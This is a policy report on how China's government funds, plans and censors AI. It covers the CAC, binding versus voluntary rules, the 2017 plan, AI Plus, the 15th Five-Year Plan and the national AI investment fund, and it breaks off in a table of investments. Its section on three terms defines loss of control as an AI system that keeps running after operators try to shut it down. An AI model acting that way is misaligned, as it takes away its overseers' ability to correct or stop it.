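# China's state promotion of AI and its political content controls

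## Who promotes and who controls AI in China

China's government promotes the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and censors AI output. It pays for research, invests in AI companies, helps them rent computing power and presses industry and public services to use their products. It also screens chatbots for political content before their makers may offer them to the public. Private companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu build the best-known Chinese models, but officials set the incentives and limits they work under.

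Many AI researchers worry about other harms, such as a model that might help someone build a biological weapon or act in ways that people can no longer stop. China can already keep a chatbot off the market, so it appears to have a tool for holding back such a model too. The question is whether China's rulers show any readiness to use it that way, or whether their controls protect only the Communist Party's hold on what people read and say. Answering it requires knowing who issues which rules, because much of what looks like a strict rule in English translation is not legally binding.

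### The bodies that promote AI

The State Council, the cabinet under China's premier, heads the ministries, and Communist Party commissions stand over both. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, locates the real political power in the Party, which works through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state organisations. (He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and he warns that outsiders see little of the turf wars, so that parts of his map are informed speculation.)

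The State Council issues the largest AI development plans. Its 2017 national AI plan mobilised ministries, research institutes, local governments and private firms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its AI Plus initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, leads the work on AI Plus. Before 2023, its work on AI was mainly building computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders were alarmed by the gap with the United States and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan notes that they never announced this role, and he cannot tell how well the coordination works. But since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on the main AI regulations.

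The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI and much of the technical groundwork. In August 2026 its officials put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, according to the Xinhua report *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote most of the 2017 plan. It has served as the office of a party commission on science since a 2023 reorganisation, and now advises the leadership and funds large national projects more than it writes rules.

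Provinces and cities also put their own money into AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet regional targets, often with little regard for demand or power supply.

### The bodies that control it

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and public AI services. It has written most of the country's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) and labels for AI-made material. It also runs the filing procedure that public chatbots must pass.

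The CAC is as much a party body as a state one. It doubles as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and which his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the party's Propaganda Department. Sheehan describes the structure differently, but the two bodies are certainly close. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on planned US-China talks about AI. As these party ties would suggest, Sheehan finds that the CAC put speech first for most of the past five years, but that over roughly the last two it has begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems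 that carry out tasks on their own).

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. Its members turn general duties into test procedures and write the safety frameworks in which China's official experts discuss catastrophe. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety, which Sheehan expects to become important in how the party-state handles the most advanced models.

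The last two members of the group are security ministries. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, enforces network-security rules and pursues cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had urged the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

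The roles of promoting and controlling AI overlap, so an agency's name on a document is weak evidence of the document's purpose. The CAC, mainly a controller, co-signed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for putting large models into industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). In April 2026 MIIT, usually a promoter, led nine other agencies in issuing trial rules on the ethics review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

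No Chinese agency has both the expertise and the authority to judge whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is too dangerous to release. The Asia Society analysis finds that some institutions understand testing while others hold the power. It finds much the same gap in Washington, so the lack of such an agency does not by itself prove that China is indifferent to the danger.

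### Which documents bind anyone

Chinese officials issue speeches, plans, "opinions", laws, measures, standards and frameworks, and news reports in English tend to call all of them rules. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, ranks some of these documents, but not speeches, plans or opinions. The Constitution ranks highest, followed in order by laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee adopts; administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the premier signs; and the rules of individual departments.

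China has no national law devoted to AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, China's planning agency, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on a "basic" and comprehensive one, with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Scholars have published their own drafts, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that these have no legal effect.

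For now the closest thing is Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the state to support AI research and computing power and to "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision", in the translation given in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. It places no duty on companies, and none of the amendment's penalty clauses refers to it. The same amendment lets regulators fine a network operator up to 10 million yuan, in the gravest cases, for failing to stop the spread of banned information. The Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), which covers the parallel rise in fines for operators of critical infrastructure, converts 10 million yuan to about US$1.43 million.

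Most of the substantive AI rules are in departmental measures, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. The CAC and six other bodies issued the best known of these, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, in the AGORA database). The term "administrative regulation", which the law firm White & Case uses for the Interim Measures, applies only to decrees of the State Council. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, gives it grounds. That is why the Interim Measures open with a list of statutes and refer back to them for most penalties. It also means that CAC officials who wanted to forbid a model because it might cause a catastrophe would need to find grounds in one of those higher instruments.

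National standards supply the technical detail. Some are mandatory and others only recommended, but a recommended standard can still have a strong effect if regulators use it as their checklist when they test a model. A voluntary framework, such as TC260's on AI safety, is not binding and is meant partly as a basis for later standards.

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observes that China's Five-Year Plans long ago became high-level guidance. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan for 2026–2030, against six in the previous one. People still act on these plans. Charles Sun describes how Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the government had finished the latest plan, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Leaders' speeches are even vaguer. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published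 in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI. That statement is too general for a company to violate, but an official who ignores the general direction of such speeches takes a career risk.

The table ranks these documents by their legal force over a company. The last three have none and are listed in order of political weight.

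| Document | Usual issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher | Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 |
| Departmental measures | CAC, NDRC, ministries | Binding, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| National standard | Standards authorities, with committees such as TC260 | Binding if mandatory; otherwise strong only where regulators test against it | Safety requirements for generative AI services |
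| Party speech | Top leaders | Political direction for officials | Xi at the World AI Conference, 2026 |
| Plan or "opinions" | State Council, ministries | Steers budgets, procurement and careers | AI Plus initiative, 2025 |
| Voluntary framework | TC260 and other expert bodies | Advice, and a source for later standards | AI Safety Governance Framework |

### Anquan, and the balance with development

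The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually suggests accidents, misuse and systems that escape control, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and the state. A Chinese official who says *anquan* may mean any of these, and may also mean that a chatbot should not criticise the Party. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, devote a footnote to the word for this reason. The opening lines of the official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* use "safety" in one phrase and "security" in the next.

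Translation can therefore make Chinese AI rules sound more concerned with dangerous capabilities than they are. An English reader would expect tests for such capabilities in the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as CSET translates the title of a draft national standard. According to CSET's summary, the draft addresses some cybersecurity problems but is mostly about stopping AI from producing content the Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power. Counting how often officials mention AI "safety" therefore tells us very little unless we also look at which danger they describe.

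*Anquan* is also the "security" in an official formula. Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and the amended Cybersecurity Law contains a similar phrase. In a May 2026 piece on joint opinions on AI agents from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, Trivium China called this approach a familiar dual-track playbook of speeding up development while tightening security.

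The formula leaves open what happens when the two conflict, but there are signs that officials lean toward development. TC260's first framework follows its line about equal emphasis with one that gives priority to "the innovative development of AI". A law-firm commentary on that framework, Mondaq's *Facing AI Employing a Safe Approach*, reports a consensus that stagnation is itself the greatest insecurity. Anyone who takes that view can reject a pause in AI development on security grounds. The new Five-Year Plan also endorses what its drafters call "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, explains that regulators let a technology run and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. This may be sensible for most products, but it is poorly suited to a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

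Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in words and in practice. Still, a regulator who wants to intervene can cite the formula as a respectable reason, and the CAC's handling of political content shows that it can be strict while the industry grows.

### Three terms and three tests

Content controls are rules on AI output. They cover political speech, pornography, false information and the labelling of AI-made material. Under Article 4 of the Interim Measures, for example, a chatbot's output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not incite people to overturn the socialist system.

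Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI. The second edition of TC260's framework, from September 2025, gives the example of extremists using AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, such as one that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. The framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

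Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs in supporting roles. They also think the newer attention to weapons and loss of control may be giving real weight to what had been mostly symbolic talk. Both can be true at once, so it helps to fix in advance what would count as restraint:

1. Does the measure name a catastrophic hazard? A general appeal to *anquan* is not enough, and neither is a ban on subversive speech.
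2. Does it bind developers? A law, a departmental measure or a mandatory standard can do so. A speech or a voluntary framework cannot.
3. Has it ever delayed or stopped a capable model? Removing a pornographic app does not count.

A "no" on the third test is weaker evidence than a "no" on either of the others. A new rule may not have had its first case yet, companies may drop a risky release before any official objects, and Chinese regulators do much of their work out of public view. The conclusion applies all three tests to every case.

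## The 2017 development plan and the AI Plus initiative

Two State Council documents set the course of Chinese AI policy. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus opinions of 2025 set targets for how widely the country should adopt AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. Neither document binds companies or carries a large budget. Ministry officials and provincial leaders put them into effect by writing their own plans to match. Both documents also have passages on safety, which are a fair guide to the dangers their drafters had in mind.

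### The goals of the 2017 plan

The State Council released the plan on 20 July 2017. It sets goals in three steps, according to DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Each step has a monetary target for the size of the "core" AI industry and a larger one for the "related" industries whose growth AI should stimulate. The drafters defined neither term, which makes the results hard to judge.

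| By | Core industry | Related industries | Technology | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced countries | First norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies | First AI laws and regulations; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | World-leading overall | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

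The plan sets out six tasks. The first is research, with eight branches of basic theory ranging from machine learning to brain-inspired and quantum computing. The others are AI industries such as robotics and self-driving vehicles, AI in public life, closer exchange between civilian and military AI, better networks and supercomputers, and a set of national research projects. The plan lists language processing last among eight key technologies, after swarm intelligence and virtual reality, and gives no indication that it would be the one to alarm the Chinese government five years later.

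The 2017 development plan already included political control among the uses of AI. It said AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. It also called for AI products for the police and an AI platform for government decisions.

The 2017 plan lists mostly social risks, including disrupted employment, invasion of privacy, and trouble for legal theory and international relations, and it calls for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its section on legal measures, headed as laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", puts driverless cars and service robots first because clear safety law would speed up their use. A separate passage on security supervision provides for an early-warning mechanism, systematic tests of AI products, and oversight of both design and applications. This oversight is to focus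 on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

Only one phrase in the plan, "robot alienation", comes close to describing a loss of control over AI. The drafters listed it among the problems that China should study with other countries, but did not explain it. It presumably means machines turning against human purposes. The plan does not mention AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, but this is weak evidence about official attitudes because no chatbot could have done that in 2017.

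### Which goals China met

China appears to have far exceeded its financial goal for 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent in a year, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is three times the core goal for 2025 and already above the core goal for 2030.

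The comparison is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what counts as AI. CAICT only recently led the drafting of two standards defining the AI sector and AI companies, which suggests that earlier totals had no agreed definition. Applications made up 55 percent of CAICT's 2025 total, while models and frameworks made up only 7 percent, or about 84 billion yuan. If only models and frameworks counted, China would have fallen far short of the 400 billion yuan goal.

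Officials also reuse the 1.2 trillion yuan figure. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported that Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, told a conference in December 2026 that China had a core AI industry of over 1.2 trillion yuan and more than 6,600 AI companies. CAICT had published both figures in August, the first as an estimate for 2025 and the second as a count for June 2026, so Wei's announcement is probably not evidence of growth since then. Output in AI-related manufacturing, such as chips and in-vehicle equipment, is a better indicator, and it grew by more than 30 percent in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily.

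Planners seem to expect AI-related industries to meet the 2017 plan's target on schedule rather than early. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan for these industries by 2030, the same figure as in the plan. His remark appears in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

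The technology goal for 2025 was easy to meet, since it required a world-leading level in only "some" technologies. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, noted that in March 2026 Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 smartest language models on one international index, more than any country except the United States. The legal goal is half met, because the CAC has issued what can loosely be called regulations and its filing procedure is a working system for assessing models, but China still has no national AI law. In March 2026 Concordia's analysts saw no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent and thought piecemeal additions to existing laws were more likely, though the NDRC has since promised to speed up the work.

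It is hard to know how much of this the plan caused. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. They described the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion" to support a broader effort than the one the companies had begun.

### How a central plan becomes local action

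The 2017 plan's chapter on resources opens with an instruction to make full use of existing finances. Government money was to guide investment while the market dominated it, with help from existing tax breaks, venture capital and research programmes. Because the plan provided so little new money, it depended on other officials adopting it.

Ministries moved quickly to carry out the State Council's 2017 plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology housed an office to implement it, and the plan also called for named units to take on each task and for yearly assessments. In December 2017, five months after the plan came out, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with concrete metrics for progress. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* includes that action plan. The Ministry of Education followed with a plan for universities,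 written specifically to implement the State Council's plan, according to its opening lines in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

AI Plus has set off the same process. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions have two appendices on how particular industries should use large models, which CSET finds unusually detailed for a national AI policy. People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported that MIIT released another plan, for the software industry, in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) lists its targets for 2028, which include putting AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies and producing 100 flagship agent applications. These targets are much easier to check than anything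 in the State Council's text.

Provinces and cities write matching plans too. Chongqing, for example, has its own five-year plan for AI, which favours robots and industry-specific agents. The last two chapters of the national Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 describe the machinery that keeps such documents in line. In the English text, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, it works roughly like this:

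1. Each province submits its development plan to the State Council's planners, who check that it fits the national one.
2. Provincial governments guide the plans of cities and counties in turn.
3. Annual plans take over the main indicators, and every region and department reports its progress to the Party's Central Committee.
4. Evaluators review the results halfway through and at the end. The Party also assesses the performance of its officials, under a "differentiated" system that the drafters promise to refine.

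The drafters distinguished binding targets, which cover areas such as public services, the environment and security, from indicative targets for industrial development. Higher authorities break binding targets down and assign responsibility for meeting them, but for indicative targets they promise only policies that make the targets easier to reach. AI adoption falls under industrial development, so a governor who falls short has to explain a poor record but has not broken a formal commitment. If Beijing wanted officials to answer for testing models for dangerous capabilities, it could in principle make that duty a binding target under security.

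The plans contain little funding, but funding tends to follow them. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Triolo reports that major banks increased lending to technology companies as the plan came out, with some aiming for growth of around 30 percent in loans to innovative firms. Sun adds that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when public buyers compare bids. Local governments also provide support, mainly through guidance funds and compute vouchers.

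China's promotion of AI seems to meet targets quickly when they are easy to count. The AI Plus opinions called for national "pilot bases", where companies can test AI applications with shared data and computing power. About 15 months later, China had more than 30 of them, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Engineers at one in Jinan, run by the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou, plan 20 demonstration projects for factory software.

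Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies running their own small data centres for years. These centres now compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud provider could. The new Five-Year Plan returns decisions about where to build data centres to the central government, a sign that Beijing sees the earlier building race as wasteful.

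Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, makes a similar point in DigiChina's forum about a much older goal, getting companies to lead innovation. Chinese planners want this because too many discoveries stay in state laboratories. The previous Five-Year Plan had one line on the problem and the new one has a chapter, which Murphy takes as a tacit admission that it is getting worse. The AI industry is also concentrated in a few places. By CAICT's figures, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80 percent of it, even though other provinces have written AI plans.

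Officials know about these problems. When the State Council published the AI Plus opinions, an NDRC official promised to avoid "superficial or herd-like behavior", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* (2025). In December 2026, Xinhua carried a similar warning from Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy about a rush to jump on the bandwagon in schools, hospitals and public administration.

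Officials who must show results will favour goals with a number and a deadline, and safety goals are harder to check. The 2017 plan set a date of 2025 for "AI security assessment and control capabilities" but gave no measure of them, and the security passage of the AI Plus opinions has neither a number nor a date. Even if China's leaders sincerely wanted more caution, lower-level officials could easily fail to act on it.

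### The AI Plus opinions

The name "AI Plus" echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy in which AI was the eleventh sub-item. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report already mentioned AI Plus in 2024, but the full programme came on 26 August 2025 with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as Document No. 11. It covers six fields:

- science and technology, including large models for research;
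- industry, from factories to farming and services;
- consumption, such as AI phones, connected cars and companionship apps;
- people's livelihoods, with AI in teaching, diagnosis and elder care;
- governance, from city management to public security;
- global cooperation, mainly open technology and help for poorer countries.

The opinions also list eight kinds of support, including data, computing power, talent and open-source development. They set a target for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The opinions promise more fiscal support and public procurement but include no budget.

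Security is the last of the eight supports. The State Council names three hazards there: models whose workings are opaque, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for better assessment in advance and for systems to monitor risks, warn of them and respond to emergencies. These measures are reasonable, and an emergency system would also be useful in a catastrophe. But the State Council names no danger on that scale in the opinions, and it sets no condition under which a developer should hold a model back.

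Other parts of the text suggest fewer obstacles for AI. The State Council wants to "optimize" the assessment and filing procedures and to tolerate more trial and error in new applications. It is more cautious about AI inside the government, which should advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". As in 2017, it also wants AI to contribute to *anquan*, by helping police spot threats early and by identifying online information more precisely.

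### What "adoption" measures

The State Council did not specify what the 70 percent target is a percentage of. It could be people, households, companies or devices in use. Translations also differ on what should be counted. CSET's translation of the opinions lists smart devices and agents, while Geopolitechs has "intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", which could include almost any software that contains an AI model. The Geopolitechs commentary interprets the target as a share of the population and compares it to the spread of mobile payments. That is a natural reading, but the text does not require it.

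Whether adoption is measured by devices or by users makes a great difference. If a family replaces an old phone with one that has a built-in AI assistant nobody uses, the family has adopted AI in a count of devices but not in a count of users. The opinions list AI phones, computers, cars and wearables among the new devices, so if devices are counted, ordinary replacement could take China a long way toward 90 percent. The government is also encouraging people to buy AI-powered devices, which it added to its consumer subsidies in 2026, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

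The opinions also do not specify who should measure AI use, and several bodies publish figures that are hard to reconcile. The China Internet Network Information Center's *Mainland China's Development Report on Generative AI Applications (2025)* (2025) put the number of generative AI users at 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. In late 2026 the NDRC put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 percent, Xinhua reported. A day after that report, Xinhua quoted MIIT's Wei as saying that AI use among major manufacturers had passed 30 percent. This figure covers only firms "above the designated size", according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), so it leaves out small workshops, where AI is probably rarer.

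The figures may differ because the NDRC counts an industry as soon as some of its companies use AI at all, while MIIT counts the companies themselves. Neither report explains the difference. China met the 2027 target early by the NDRC's figure, but was less than halfway there by MIIT's.

The National Data Administration tracks a more concrete measure, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) used each day. That number rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). AI use has clearly grown very quickly, but an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, so the count doesn't measure how many people or firms use AI or whether they benefit.

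*China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati of the Berlin China think tank MERICS, treats the percentages as signals to Party cadres and companies about where to put their efforts. She finds the real instructions in the provincial and sectoral plans. She would rather measure output per worker in each industry, because widespread adoption is of little use if productivity does not rise. She also notes that many of the local governments now joining in are short of cash and that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

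Arcesati's reading seems right, and it explains why the vagueness has done little harm to the campaign. Provincial leaders don't need a definition of "penetration" to see that Beijing wants more AI. For the same reason, the 70 percent figure is not a commitment that China will visibly keep or break in 2027.

### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The legislature passed the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026. Much of its AI content repeats the AI Plus opinions almost word for word, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* shows. A chapter on computing power, algorithms and data promises public purchases of computing services, cheaper computing for small firms and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The plan also calls for progress on agents and robots, and for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

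Commentators disagree about that last phrase. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference in a major national policy document to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, prefers this more modest reading. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* stressed that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. It does come up at least once more, in the plan's list of major research projects, which includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" alongside deep-sea and space exploration.

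The quarrel over a phrase is part of a larger disagreement about whether China favours industrial use of AI over frontier research. Most analysts think it does. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritises broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* (2026) compares the approach to the industrial policy that made China dominant in electric vehicles. Chen finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models.

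The think tank Bruegel, by contrast, interprets the plan as a sign that Beijing wants to be the world's dominant technological power, which it cannot become without leading at the frontier. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" for key technologies, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed its confident tone. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa also sees a strong resemblance to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as central to strategic competition.

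The two readings are partly compatible, because chips and very large computing clusters can be used both for factory inspection systems and for training frontier models. Planners can fund both without deciding which matters more, and companies such as DeepSeek, whose chief executive openly aims for AGI, remain free to pursue it. The text still emphasises applying AI over developing general AI. Its detailed passages are about industries and datasets, and the line on general AI has no deadline or target.

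Trivium suggests two reasons for Beijing's cautious wording on AGI. Beijing may doubt that ever-larger models are the only route to general AI, and it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Both reasons reflect doubt that pursuing AGI would succeed, rather than fear of what such a system might do. Nothing in this reasoning would stop Chinese officials from pursuing AGI if they became convinced that it was close and profitable.

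The plan has more on safety than its predecessor, which mentioned it only briefly. It covers risk management over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Concordia's analysis, the wording closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's leading body, in April 2025. That gives it political weight. But the only concrete risks in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, while it repeatedly mentions AI's effect on jobs.

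Others at the same March meetings went further. The MIIT minister gave safety special emphasis and told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin and a member of China's top political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. These remarks show that concern about losing control of AI is respectable in Beijing. Concordia's analysts argue that general language suits a document meant to last five years. That is fair, and such language also leaves room for stricter rules later.

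Since then, the two leading ministries have continued to put applications first. At an NDRC press conference in late 2026, Wang Ruomeng named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for AI Plus, where machines could spare people from danger. He also promised stronger AI regulation by 2030. Wei, at MIIT, spoke of high-end chips and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings behave. He looked to the national AI fund for money and expects it to attract more private capital.

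## State guidance funds and the National AI Industry Investment Fund

China's central government set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The fund buys shares in AI companies and owns a small part of DeepSeek. It is a guidance fund, which means it invests public money to draw other capital into industries the state favours. China had more than 1,800 guidance funds by the end of 2021. They make the state a part-owner of companies that it also regulates. As an investor, the state can set conditions before it pays, and these could in principle include safety tests.

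### How a guidance fund works

In January 2025 the State Council (2025) issued guiding opinions on how governments should run these funds. Practice often differs, since the opinions are partly an attempt to correct it, but a fund goes through roughly these stages:

1. A government approves the fund. The State Council decides on national funds, while provinces and cities decide on their own. A county has to ask a higher government.
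2. The government pays in money from its budget and other investors join. Officials call the outside money "social capital", which sounds private but includes money from state-owned companies and state banks.
3. A manager takes charge. Most funds are limited partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, describe a government agency as the typical general partner, with a veto over investments. The State Council prefers professional managers with a good record, and would limit officials to monitoring and sending observers.
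4. The manager invests, either directly in companies or through a "fund of funds", which buys into smaller sub-funds that then pick the companies.
5. Many local governments oblige the manager to invest a set share of the money in their area. The State Council encourages them to lower or drop these ratios, because they lead cities to compete for the same companies.
6. The fund sells its shares, for instance after a company has joined a stock exchange, and the partners divide the proceeds.

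The last stage can take many years. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the Ministry of Finance founded in 2017, led a 600 million yuan funding round for the speech-technology company Unisound in 2018. Unisound listed in Hong Kong seven years later, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a comparison of three state funds by a trade account.

The State Council sets no fixed formula for sharing losses. It asks for fair treatment of all investors and leaves the details to each partnership agreement, so taxpayers bear at least the government's share. It also wants evaluators to tolerate normal investment risk, not to blame managers who did due diligence, and not to judge a fund by one project or one bad year, since managers who fear punishment for any loss will avoid young companies.

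In January 2026, Shanghai's three funds of funds chose 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants. Six of the 17 are for AI and the rest are for chips and biomedicine. The city's funds planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the sub-funds' 22.89 billion yuan total, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Other investors would therefore contribute about 3.9 yuan for each yuan from the city's funds. The average sub-fund would hold about 1.35 billion yuan, including 277 million from the city's funds. If it lost half its money and the partners shared the loss in proportion, the city's funds would lose about 140 million yuan and the other investors about 535 million.

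This multiplier is a poor measure of private investment. If a state bank supplies some of the other 18 billion yuan, that money counts as capital the city has attracted, even though it is also public.

Funds of funds also separate the government from the companies it finances. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money from government funds passed through intermediate funds, and they had to trace it through as many as four layers to reach the companies. A ministry that wanted to attach a safety condition to its money would have to get that condition into the agreement at every layer.

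### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

The industry and finance ministries founded the AI fund together, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025). It was registered on 17 January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The money isn't quite new, because all but 60 million yuan comes from the third phase of the national chip fund (the "Big Fund"). That phase dates from May 2024 and has 19 state backers, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*. The AI fund has therefore attracted no private capital at the top level, and it can multiply its money only through investors who join it in particular deals.

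Guozhi Investment manages the National AI Industry Investment Fund from Shanghai for a 13-year term. The fund may invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. In April 2025, Zhang Jianhua, the official in charge of it at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), described it as a fund for early-stage projects, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025).

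Its best-known investments since then have been in companies past the early stage. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) counted three disclosed direct investments by October 2026, all in leading model developers. That month Wei told reporters that the fund had invested in a batch of good projects, but he didn't name them. The tally on Sina, which draws on company registrations as well as press reports, lists about 16 investments and puts disclosed spending at about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months. The managers have never published a list, so the real figure could be much higher.

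| Company | Business | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% |
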